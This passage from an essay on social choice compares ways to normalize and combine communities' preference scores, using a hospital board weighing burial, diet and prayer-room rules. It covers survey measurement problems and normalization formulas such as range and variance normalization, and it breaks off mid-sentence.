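Membership weights determine how much a community counts, but its members' scores must still be combined into a single column. Suppose that 60% of a community's members score rule X at +5, the other 40% score it at −5, and nobody cares about Y or Z. The average for X is +1. If the board normalizes the community's column after averaging, the +1 becomes +2.0, the same score a unanimous community would get, because X has the only nonzero score in the column. If the board normalizes each member's scores first, 60% of members count as +2 and 40% as −2, and the average is +0.4.

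The order of averaging and rescaling can decide the vote. If A were this divided community and had twice the weight of B and of C, rule X would pass at +1.89 if the board averaged first and fail at −1.31 if it rescaled members first. Averaging first also means that a small change in opinion can greatly change a community's influence. A community of 1,000 split exactly in half has no influence on X, but if one opponent becomes a supporter, making the split 501 to 499, the community counts at full strength.

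Averaging first is defensible when the community acts as a body. If A's members debated the rule, voted, and agreed to abide by the result, the 40% have accepted a common position, and the board has no more reason to discount it than to discount a law that passed narrowly. But if members only filled in a questionnaire, they never agreed to have their weight counted for the other side, so it is better to rescale each person's figures before averaging. Rescaling first also removes the gain from merging B and C, because everyone's figures are already on the common scale when they are combined.

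But rescaling members first erases differences in how strongly they feel. Suppose the 60% are devout and score X at +5, while the 40% are lapsed members who find it slightly inconvenient and score it at −0.5. Normalization turns the −0.5 into −2, and the community again counts as +0.4. If members use the scale in the same way, as people with a common upbringing might, the board can avoid both problems by averaging the raw scores and dividing by the members' average spread, rather than by the spread of the averaged scores. The evenly matched community still counts as +0.4, while the community of devout and lapsed members counts as about +1.75.

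### Weights that change with the circumstances

All these weights stay the same whatever the board is deciding. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that weights should change with the circumstances, because a moral theory can be more reliable in some than in others. They describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Judging the value of the insulin means predicting how long the blockade will last, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to do well.

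They therefore multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, separately for each action, and rescale the results to add up to 1. In one of their cases, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which requires it to calculate the consequences of every action, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which requires it to follow established rules and calculate only where no rule applies. Every calculation gets a reliability of 0.1, but the rule to save lives, which covers the patient, gets 1.

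| Theory | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer saving the insulin, yet the robot saves the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every party ranks higher should also rank higher overall. The adjustment causes the violation, because with the original credences for both actions, saving the insulin would win by 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that a class of methods can violate the principle in this way, including both adjustment formulas they propose.

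They accept the result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a larger share of women than of men in each department but a smaller share overall, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that methods that ignore context are at fault and propose adjusted credences as the remedy, but they don't claim that either formula is the right one.

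The analogy does little to help their case. The departmental figures are the better guide to whether Berkeley treated women unfairly, which suggests that the robot should follow the preference its theories share. The method is also technically flawed, because weights that differ between options require the parties' scales to share a zero as well as a unit. On an interval scale, adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores changes neither what the theory recommends nor how strongly. But under the adjusted weights, it raises the insulin's weighted score to 2.8 and the patient's only to 2.74, so the robot changes its choice.

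A board can account for unreliable predictions without this problem by correcting the scores instead of the weights. If the blockade may end soon, the insulin is worth less by both theories' standards, so both of its scores should fall. Likewise, medical evidence against C's belief about broth would be a reason for C to reconsider its −3, not for the board to reduce C's say over the kitchen.

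## Measuring how much each tradition cares

The hospital board has taken each community's figures as given, but someone has to collect them. The board could hand out questionnaires, ask people to make choices, or look at what they have already given up for their convictions. Some of these methods show how much a community cares about one issue compared with another, and some may also show how much it cares compared with other communities. The board needs both comparisons before it can add the columns.

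### Ratings, rankings and trade-offs

The easiest method is to ask people to rate how important an issue is to them. Most surveys use a *Likert scale*, a row of labelled options running, for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ratings do contain information about intensity. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) cites earlier research which found that people who feel strongly about a policy and call it very important are more likely to act on their opinion. But people can exaggerate without penalty, and although the options are ordered, the distances between them are unknown. If B's members call the prayer room "moderately important" and the meat-free kitchen "very important", the board must decide whether these labels stand for 3 and 4 or for 2 and 6.

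The assumed spacing between answer options can change the outcome. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examines the *Kandidattest*, a Danish website that matches voters with election candidates by comparing their answers on political issues. The spacing affected which parties the site favoured and how it treated moderate and more strongly opinionated candidates.

How important an issue is to a party also differs from how much that party stands to gain or lose from a decision about it. A community may consider prayer essential but gain little from a prayer room because it has a chapel next door. The board should therefore ask how much better or worse each rule would make things for each party. Even then, a rating gives only a rough idea of a party's relative concerns, and it can be compared with another party's rating only if both understand the labels in the same way.

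A simpler format asks only whether a preference is strong or weak, which many preference datasets already record. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) recommends it as easier to answer than a request for exact utilities, and counts a preference as strong when

$$u(x) - u(y) \geq \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The model uses the same threshold for every voter, which assumes the common unit that the board is looking for. If A's members call a preference strong at a lower threshold than C's, A will report more strong preferences even when the stakes are equal.

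Rankings avoid the problem of spacing because they record the order of issues but not the distances between them. A community that cares only about burial and one that finds burial slightly more important than diet would both rank burial first. A ranking therefore doesn't measure how much more a party cares about one issue than another, or whether one party cares more about an issue than another party does. Cavaillé and colleagues add that ranking exercises usually cover no more than five issues and need a separate question about whether the respondent is for or against each proposal.

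Forced trade-offs are more informative. In a *conjoint* survey, respondents choose between packages of policies. Community B would choose the prayer room alone (+3) over the meat-free kitchen combined with the faster release of bodies (+4 − 2 = +2). Enough such choices reveal the ratios between B's stakes. Cavaillé and colleagues left conjoint surveys out of their comparison because they yield estimates for groups instead of individuals, but group estimates are enough for a board that wants one column per community. Like choices between gambles, though, choices between packages cannot show how one community's stakes compare with another's.

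### Budgets of points

Another way to make people choose is *cumulative voting*, in which each person divides a fixed number of points among the issues. Respondents in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) rated this method 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, against 6.06 for ranking, and 75% preferred it. But when asked about voting methods in general, they leaned towards a simple method over a more accurate but complex one.

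The board can infer relative stakes from the points only if people divide them sincerely. If each point is equally likely to decide any of the three votes, B does best by putting all its points on the kitchen, where a win is worth 4, and none on the prayer room, where a win is worth 3. The board then couldn't tell that B cares about the prayer room.

*Quadratic voting* removes this incentive by making each further vote on an issue cost more credits. Casting $n$ votes costs $n^2$ credits, so the first vote costs one credit, the second three and the third five. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) places the method between cumulative voting and approval voting, in which voters can support another option without using up any votes.

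Because the price of an extra vote rises roughly in proportion to the votes already bought, B does best by making its votes proportional to its stakes. Two votes against X, four for Y and three for Z cost 4 + 16 + 9 = 29 credits. If every community has 100 credits and can buy fractions of a vote, B can multiply these numbers by $\sqrt{100/29}$, or about 1.86. The same calculation for A and C gives this result:

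| Rule | A | B | C | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: faster release of the dead | +10.0 | −3.7 | −6.9 | −0.6 |
| Y: meat-free kitchen | 0 | +7.4 | −5.1 | +2.3 |
| Z: prayer room | 0 | +5.6 | +5.1 | +10.7 |

The ratios within each column are the same as in the original figures, so the method measures intensity within a party. It doesn't compare intensity between parties, because A would cast ten votes for X however much it cared. Variance normalization gives exactly these figures divided by five, including the −0.11 by which rule X narrowly failed. A board that gives every community the same number of credits has therefore already normalized their stakes.

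Voters could instead buy votes with money, so a community with more at stake could spend more. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports that Lalley and Weyl proved quadratic pricing leads to the utilitarian result if everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome. But this measures how much each community cares in money, and a pound is worth less to a rich community than to a poor one.

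### Testing votes against behaviour

Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether quadratic voting measures intensity better than rating scales do. They defined intensity by behaviour: the more strongly someone prefers a policy to the status quo, the more likely she is to take costly action for it. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 Americans from a representative panel about ten issues, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three formats:

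- a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support;
- the same scale plus a five-point question about the issue's personal importance, with the two answers multiplied together;
- 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies at quadratic prices.

Respondents then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give, if they won, to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. (The researchers later discovered that funding rules barred such donations, and paid the winners in full.) In a second round four months later, 1,569 respondents could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could change a gift to a stranger after learning his political views.

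The quadratic votes predicted donations better than the plain ratings did. For gun control, the estimated difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger with votes than with ratings. In the second round, the estimated effects for votes were at least twice those for ratings, though the smaller sample made them less precise. The importance question improved predictions less, and its improvement over plain ratings was not statistically significant for any of the six outcomes.

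The advantage seems to come from separating people who would otherwise give the same answer. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women. When respondents had to buy votes, those who bought more were more likely to be women, who stood to gain directly.

Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. About 6% of respondents dropped out, compared with 1% for the other formats, and the answers became noisier as they became more informative. The experiment couldn't show whether the improvement came from the quadratic rule or from having to compare issues.

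It shows that people's priorities help predict which of them will act, but not that equal numbers of votes represent equal stakes. Cavaillé and colleagues themselves doubt that two people who each spend nine credits on a policy necessarily care about it equally.

Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, tested quadratic voting and storable votes, which let people save votes for the issues they care about most. They asked two samples of Californians about four initiatives planned for the 2016 ballot. Both systems let minorities win sometimes and led to higher total welfare than majority voting. But total welfare is itself a sum of different people's stakes, so it cannot show that either system measured those stakes on a common scale.

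### Sacrifices

Besides donations, a hospital can look for other sacrifices people make in everyday life. Some families in A may drive a dying parent to a distant hospital that releases bodies at once, which shows that a prompt burial matters more to them than avoiding the long drive. Comparing what people in a community give up for different causes reveals the relative stakes of those causes for them.

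Sacrifices can also help the board compare communities, if it can judge how hard each sacrifice is for the people making it. A two-hour drive is harder for a family without a car, and $50 is a larger loss to someone poor. Families may also make the journey because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't, and those with no other hospital within reach have had no chance to show how much they care. Used carefully, sacrifices are still the best direct evidence the board is likely to get of how much is at stake for different communities.

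If the party is a doctrine, the board can look at the sacrifices its teaching requires. Suppose A's law requires mourners to break the day of rest if necessary to bury someone on time. This shows that burial outranks rest in A's teaching, whatever individual members feel, but not how burial in A's teaching compares with the vigil in C's.

### Why the same answer can mean different things

Most boards will still rely on questionnaires, which are cheaper than studying behaviour. Answers from different communities are hard to compare partly because of *response styles*, which are habits of using a scale in a particular way regardless of the question. Someone with an *acquiescent* style tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, while someone with an *extreme* style tends to choose the ends of the scale.

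If B's members add 1 to every score out of politeness, rule X's total rises from −1 to 0 and the kitchen's from +1 to +2. The board can cancel this by asking half of them about the opposite proposals, such as keeping the present menu, because their politeness then raises the scores for the other side. A habit of giving extreme scores is harder to remove, because it multiplies all of a community's scores, as A did when it wrote +10 instead of +5, and reversing the question doesn't change the multiplier.

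Some habits in answering surveys affect one country's results more than another's. The blog post *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) finds that American respondents tend to describe themselves favourably on every trait, which distorts comparisons with Japan. When this habit is corrected for, the Japanese appear more conscientious, extraverted and open to experience than the Americans.

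People may also judge themselves by different standards. Heine, Lehman and colleagues argue in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that respondents tend to compare themselves with others in their own culture, which leads to a *reference-group effect*. A man who is 5'9" may call himself tall where the average is 5'8", while one who is 5'11" may call himself short where the average is six feet. Similarly, a member of A who buries her dead before sunset, as all her neighbours do, may describe her devotion as ordinary. The effect can therefore hide the largest differences between communities.

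To test this, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. They all completed a questionnaire about independence and attachment to the group three times, once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. Specialists on Japan had predicted that the Canadians would be more independent and the Japanese more attached to the group. This pattern explained only 3% of the variation in answers to the usual form, but 31% when each group compared itself with people from the other country. The pattern reversed when people compared themselves with their own compatriots.

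People asked to compare themselves with foreigners may simply repeat stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also analysed answers to the usual form from larger groups of students. Canadians of European descent differed from Canadians of Asian descent in the predicted way, as did Japanese people who had lived in the West from those who had not. But the pattern was absent when the researchers compared all the Canadians with all the Japanese, as one would expect if people in the same country share a standard of comparison.

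Behavioural evidence suggests the same. In *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, behavioural and demographic indicators of conscientiousness correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, but not with people's self-ratings. The reference-group effect is still disputed, however. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls it widely discussed but under-examined, and tests its premise on data from two large international surveys.

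### Centring and standardizing the answers

One common correction uses only the respondent's own answers. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed surveys in which people rate how important values such as security, tradition and benevolence are as guiding principles in their lives. Researchers usually *centre* the ratings by subtracting each person's average from each of her answers. Suppose one person rates burial, diet and prayer at 7, 5 and 6, and another rates them at 3, 1 and 2. After centring, both score +1, −1 and 0.

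Schwartz defends centring by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so only their relative importance matters. That is a good reason to use centring for predicting what one person will do. But the hospital board wants to know whether the first person has more at stake than the second, and centring removes any evidence of that difference.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can be meaningful, because someone who rates every value highly may be more guided by values in general, not just more inclined to give high numbers. They also cite He and van de Vijver, who, after a longitudinal study, advised against correcting for response styles and noted that these styles share variance with personality and values.

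Centring causes another problem when a score of zero means no gain or loss. It would turn A's scores of +5, 0 and 0 into +3.3, −1.7 and −1.7, so A would count as opposing the meat-free kitchen and the prayer room, although it is indifferent to both. If the board centred all three columns, the kitchen's total would fall from +1 to −1.

*Within-person standardization* goes further and also divides by the spread of the person's answers:

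$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_k$ is her rating of issue $k$, $\bar r$ is her average rating and $s$ is the standard deviation of her ratings. This removes an extreme style, but ratings of 7, 1 and 1 become identical to ratings of 5, 3 and 3. The first person may care intensely about burial and hardly at all about anything else, while the second has only a mild preference.

No calculation based on the ratings alone can separate habit from concern. Suppose each answer has the form

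$$r_k = a + b\,u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the person's real concern about issue $k$, $a$ is her tendency to give high answers and $b$ is how widely she uses the scale. Doubling $b$ and halving every $u_k$ would produce exactly the same answers. By giving everyone the same spread, standardization removes $b$, but it also removes real differences in how strongly people feel. It is variance normalization applied to the items on a questionnaire. A board that standardizes its data before choosing a normalization formula has therefore already chosen one.

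### Anchoring vignettes

*Anchoring vignettes* are descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate themselves and several of these people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the fictional people should reveal differences in how they use the scale.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, tried this with a question about how much say people have in government. Their fictional characters all lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to help and is likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. The simplest correction replaces the number a respondent gives herself with her position relative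 to the characters. With these three, the corrected scale runs from 1, for someone who places herself below Moses, to 7, for someone above Alison.

The researchers surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. On the uncorrected scale, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

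A hospital could use characters who care about something to different degrees. One might give up an hour's pay to attend a friend's concert, and another a month's pay to recover a grandmother's ring. Suppose a member of A rates the concert at 2, the ring at 5 and prompt burial at 6, while a member of C rates the concert at 5, the ring at 9 and the vigil at 8. On the raw scores, C's member seems to care more. A simplified formula from King and colleagues sets the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1:

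$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{own rating} - \text{lower vignette}}{\text{higher vignette} - \text{lower vignette}}$$

A's member now scores (6 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1.33 and C's member (8 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.75. Unlike standardization, this method allows one community to care more than another about everything.

The vignette method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each character's position in the same way. The second is plausible for Moses, whose political situation the text describes. It is less plausible for the owner of the ring, because people used to large religious sacrifices may think that someone who gives up a month's pay cares only moderately. The gap between the two vignettes serves as the common unit, so the comparison is reliable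 only to the extent that this gap means the same to A and C.

Vignettes can also be useful when they aren't used to correct survey answers. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to identify in which of nine European countries people use a scale differently from respondents elsewhere.

### Tests of measurement invariance

Researchers can also test statistically whether a questionnaire works in the same way in different groups. They model the answer to item $j$ as

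$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j\,\eta + \text{error}$$

where $\eta$ is the underlying concern, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer responds to it and $\nu_j$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero. *Configural invariance* means that the same items measure the same concerns in every group. *Metric invariance* requires equal values of $\lambda_j$ as well, and *scalar invariance* also requires equal values of $\nu_j$. Researchers need scalar invariance before they can compare group averages. The European Social Survey's short version of Schwartz's questionnaire has metric invariance across countries, but scalar invariance only within some groups of countries.

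These tests can reveal that a question means something different in one community. If "respect for the dead" refers to burial in A and to the vigil in C, it may relate differently to the other items in each community. But the tests cannot detect that a community uses a narrower range of answers on every question. Since $\eta$ has no natural unit, researchers usually fix one by setting $\lambda_j$ to 1 for a chosen item in every group. If C's members halved all their answers, the model would fit equally well with the same values of $\lambda_j$ and half as much spread in $\eta$. C would pass the test of metric invariance, and the board would still not know whether C's members were cautious with numbers or had less at stake. To set C's scale, the board would need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as comparable sacrifices, or a principle such as equal say.

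## Choosing a normalization formula

A board without reliable outside evidence about how much the communities have at stake can still set the communities' scales by normalization. But it has to choose which statistic to make equal across them, and whether the hospital adopts rule X depends on that choice.

### Six formulas

The hospital can combine its three rules into eight packages. If the value of one rule to a community doesn't depend on the others, the community's utility for a package is the sum of its gains from the rules in it.

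| Package | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 5 | −2 | −4 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X and Y | 5 | 2 | −7 |
| X and Z | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 5 | 5 | −4 |

Let $u(x)$ be a party's utility for option $x$, and suppose there are $n$ equally likely options with mean utility $\bar u$ and median utility $m$. Six formulas for the party's scale $s$ are:

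- **Range:** $s = \max u - \min u$
- **Max-mean:** $s = \max u - \bar u$
- **Mean-min:** $s = \bar u - \min u$
- **Standard deviation:** $s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_x (u(x)-\bar u)^2}$
- **Mean absolute deviation from the median:** $s = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_x |u(x)-m|$
- **Mean absolute difference:** $s = \tfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_x\sum_y |u(x)-u(y)|$

Range is the zero-one rule when applied to people and Lockhart's rule when applied to moral theories. The economist Amartya Sen mentioned mean-min and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned max-mean, but only to argue that range was an arbitrary choice. (Sen's version sets the worst option's value at 0 and makes the values of all options sum to 1, which is equivalent to mean-min if every party faces the same number of options.) Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord added the other three in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic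 comparisons*. Dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to variance normalization.

For separate yes-or-no votes like the hospital's, two of the formulas have shortcuts. A party's best package contains every rule it wants and no others, and its worst package is the reverse, so the range is the sum of its gains and losses with the minus signs dropped. For B this is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each rule appears in half of the packages, so a gain of $g_k$ contributes $g_k^2/4$ to the variance, and the contributions add up:

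$$\text{range} = \sum_k |g_k|, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$$

B's standard deviation is therefore $\tfrac12\sqrt{4+16+9}$, or 2.69. The other two statistics have to be calculated from the packages. B's median utility is 2.5, and its eight utilities differ from the median by 2.25 on average. The utilities of two packages drawn at random, with repeats allowed, differ by 3.06 on average.

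| Formula | A's scale | B's scale | C's scale | Net score for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 | 9 | 10 | +0.38 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.5 | 3.06 | 3.25 | +0.12 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.69 | 2.92 | −0.11 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | −0.49 |

Each score in the last column is A's gain of 5 minus B's loss of 2 and C's loss of 4, after dividing each figure by its community's scale. For range, the score is 5/5 − 2/9 − 4/10 = +0.38. Because each formula has its own unit, the formulas are better compared by the ratio of support to opposition than by the size of their scores. A's support for X is 1.61 times B and C's combined opposition under range, 1.06 times under mean absolute difference, 0.95 times under standard deviation and 0.80 times under mean absolute deviation.

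Max-mean and mean-min lead to the same decisions as range here. Every package has an opposite that contains exactly the rules it leaves out, so the mean is always halfway between the best and the worst. All six formulas select the kitchen rule and the prayer room.

### Why range favours a party with one concern

Range favors A because A cares about only one rule. If a party has $k$ concerns of equal size, each counts as $1/k$ after normalizing by range and as $2/\sqrt{k}$ after normalizing by standard deviation. So when a party with a single concern disagrees about it with a party that has four, the first party's preference counts four times as much as the second's under range and twice as much under standard deviation.

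Variance normalization matches quadratic voting with equal budgets, where a community can cast more votes in total by spreading them over several issues than by concentrating them. Range normalization matches cumulative voting if every community honestly divides its points in proportion to its stakes. In cumulative voting, a community's total is the same however it spreads its points.

Mean absolute deviation goes furthest in the other direction. If A wanted the prayer room as much as the quick release of its dead, its deviation would still be 2.5, so it would have full strength on both rules. A single-issue party therefore loses no influence on its first concern by gaining a second that is no larger. That seems too generous, because a community with two equal concerns then has twice as much total influence as a community with one.

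### The axiomatic case for range

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities *relative utilitarianism*. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Kenneth Arrow attributed the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. It therefore excludes information about how strongly members feel.

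In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the group's preferences respond to changes in the intensity of people's preferences. They show that, for preferences over lotteries, the only method that satisfies the weaker conditions is to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them. Anyone who prefers variance normalization must therefore reject at least one of these conditions. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, Dhillon and Mertens don't assume that people's utilities are comparable to begin with.

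*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) adds an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises, which leave the coefficients of the sum open. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength about two options, and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure strength in probabilities. B's gain from the prayer room is 3 of the 9 points between its worst and best packages, so it is worth as much to B as an increase of 1/3 in the probability of getting its best package instead of its worst.

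They acknowledge that comparing people in this way is a normative judgement, which treats everyone as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. This judgement also determines the result, since a board that measured strength in standard deviations could add the same impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises and arrive at variance normalization instead. The derivation therefore shows which assumption a defender of range normalization has to accept, without giving the board an independent reason to accept it.

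Some formulas don't use the best and worst options. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a method by Fleurbaey and Zuber that makes a little extra consumption at the poverty line worth the same to everyone. This could work for the hospital's individual patients, but not for a religious teaching, which has no consumption to compare.

### Fixing the sum

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes that each moral theory distribute the same number of points among the options. If a theory originally gives option $x$ the value $c_x$, its normalized value is

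$$C_x = c_x\,\frac{S}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i \geq 0$$

where $S$ is the fixed total. Leicht bases this on the moral parliament, but also wants the rule to leave room for differences in stakes. Compare a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. With 100 points to distribute, total utilitarianism gives almost all of them to the larger world, while average utilitarianism splits them 49.75 to 50.25. Total utilitarianism therefore has far more influence on this choice, as Leicht thinks it should.

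But this result depends on where the scale begins. If average utilitarianism measured wellbeing from a baseline of 100, the two worlds would score 0 and 1, and the smaller one would get all 100 points, even though the theory would rank every option and gamble as before. Leicht replies that most theories have a natural zero or at least some information about ratios.

In the hospital example, the outcome depends on that reply. If each community gives its worst package 0, their totals are 20, 36 and 40, and with 100 points each, rule X passes by 25 − 5.6 − 10 = +9.4. If A instead adds 5 to its figure for every package, its total rises to 60, its support for X falls to 8.3 points, and the rule fails at −7.2. Leaving things as they are is a natural zero for all three communities, but B and C consider some packages worse than that, and the formula doesn't allow negative values.

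A fixed sum makes more sense when people are dividing up goods, because getting nothing is a natural zero. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, calls normalized utilities standard in computational social choice, the field in which computer scientists study voting and allocation. The usual assumption is that each person's utilities for all the items add up to one. If a bundle is worth the sum of its items, getting everything is then worth one to each person, so the rule is again range normalization.

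### Four kinds of party

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first test the formulas on examples. Suppose the hospital must choose one of ten menus. One community can eat every menu except the tenth, and another can eat only the tenth. Each scores a menu 10 if its members can eat it and 0 if they can't. The first community's utilities are *top-heavy*, with most options near the top and a few far below. The second community's are *bottom-heavy*.

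Whichever menu the hospital chooses, exactly one of the communities goes without food, so there is no obvious reason to favour either. But the top-heavy community's maximum is only 1 above its mean, while the bottom-heavy community's is 9 above. Max-mean therefore gives the top-heavy community nine times the influence of the other, and mean-min does the reverse. Range, standard deviation, mean absolute difference and mean absolute deviation all treat the two equally.

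Both rejected formulas have had some support. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, favours max-mean on intuitive grounds, because it measures how far a party can get from a randomly chosen policy to its best one. Leicht, whose rule resembles mean-min, argues that a bottom-heavy theory strongly favours one particular option, so it should have more influence when only one option will be chosen. If that option is impossible, the theory has almost no influence on what is chosen instead, whereas a top-heavy theory still has points on its other options. This describes the rule accurately but doesn't defend it well in the hospital example, where the community that can eat only the tenth menu would get its way because the other community is less fussy.

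The remaining two cases count against range. A *bipolar* party places its options at two levels with little variation within each, for example because its teaching divides actions into forbidden and permitted. An *outlier* party rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good or bad. Range depends only on the extremes, so a rare catastrophe on the outlier party's scale reduces the importance of everything else it cares about.

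Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a woman with 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism in which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. Range normalization makes the lie as wrong under absolutism as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

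Variance normalization reduces the absolutist theory's influence, but it doesn't always permit her to lie. Suppose half the options she might face violate the absolutist theory, so that lying ranks two standard deviations below telling the truth on its scale. If the standard deviation on the utilitarian scale is 100 lives, saving a family of four scores 0.99 × 4/100, or about 0.04, against 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 for telling the truth, so she may lie. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, because vast disasters come up more often, saving the family scores about 0.004 and she has to tell the truth.

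At the hospital, A is the bipolar party, since half of the packages are worth 0 to it and the other half 5. Range therefore treats rule X as mattering as much to A as the whole difference between C's best package (the prayer room alone) and its worst (X and Y without the prayer room) matters to C. This is less absurd than the murderer's case, because A has a third of the weight rather than 1%, and burial may really matter that much to its members. The murderer's case is a strong objection to range when some parties' worst options are remote catastrophes, but a much weaker one when every option is an ordinary hospital rule.

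### Equal distance from indifference

Besides giving examples, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state the principle of equal say in two mathematical forms. In one, a party that is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result, and a party has more say the further its utilities are from indifference.

To measure this distance, they treat the utilities as coordinates. With two options, each utility function is a point in a plane, and the points where both options have the same utility form a diagonal line. Normalization moves every party's point to the same distance from that line. With more options there are more dimensions, but the idea is the same. The distance from a function $u$ to the nearest uniform function, which gives every option the value $c$, is

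$$d_p(u) = \min_c \Big(\sum_x |u(x)-c|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ determines which statistic comes out:

- With $p = 2$, the ordinary straight-line or Euclidean distance, the nearest $c$ is the mean, and the distance is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation.
- With $p = 1$, the nearest $c$ is the median, and the distance is $n$ times the mean absolute deviation.
- As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest deviation counts. The nearest $c$ is then midway between the extremes, and the distance is half the range.

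One can think of the distance as how much of an equal allowance each party uses for its influence. With $p = 1$, all eight of A's packages count toward this amount, and each is 2.5 from the middle of its scale. When only the largest deviation counts, one package determines the amount and the other seven add nothing. B and C benefit less from this because most of their packages are closer to the middle, so A's position improves as the exponent rises.

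This argument rules out max-mean and mean-min, but not range or mean absolute deviation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct" here, but note that it is the only distance in the family that treats all directions in the space equally. That is a good reason to use it for physical space, where turning an object doesn't change its length. The reason is weaker for the board, because a rotated axis would represent a mixture of packages, some with negative shares, that the board could never adopt.

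Changing the exponent from 2 to 3 changes the result of the vote on X. X then scores +0.12 when the deviations are averaged, so the board adopts the rule and A's dead are buried on time instead of late. The idea of equal distance doesn't explain why the timing of burials should depend on the exponent.

### Equal voting power

The other form of equal say is based on voting power, a party's chance of deciding the outcome, which also underlies Penrose's square-root rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when a party receives a tiny additional weight $\varepsilon$ and nobody knows what the other parties want.

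Suppose the party prefers option $x$ to option $y$ by $\Delta$, and the other parties' combined score for $y$ is higher by an unknown amount $D$. The extra weight changes the result only if $D$ is between 0 and roughly $\varepsilon\Delta$. If $D$ is spread smoothly around zero with density $f(0)$, the chance of this is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{decisive}) \approx f(0)\,\varepsilon\,\Delta$$

A party that cares twice as much about the choice is therefore twice as likely to change it. Averaged over all pairs of options, this chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference. If equal voting power means an equal chance of changing the choice, the board should normalize by the mean absolute difference, and rule X passes.

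But a party has more to gain from deciding some choices than others. For utilitarianism, getting its way about a pinprick matters much less than getting its way about a million deaths. If a decisive vote is worth $\Delta$, the expected benefit of the extra weight is approximately

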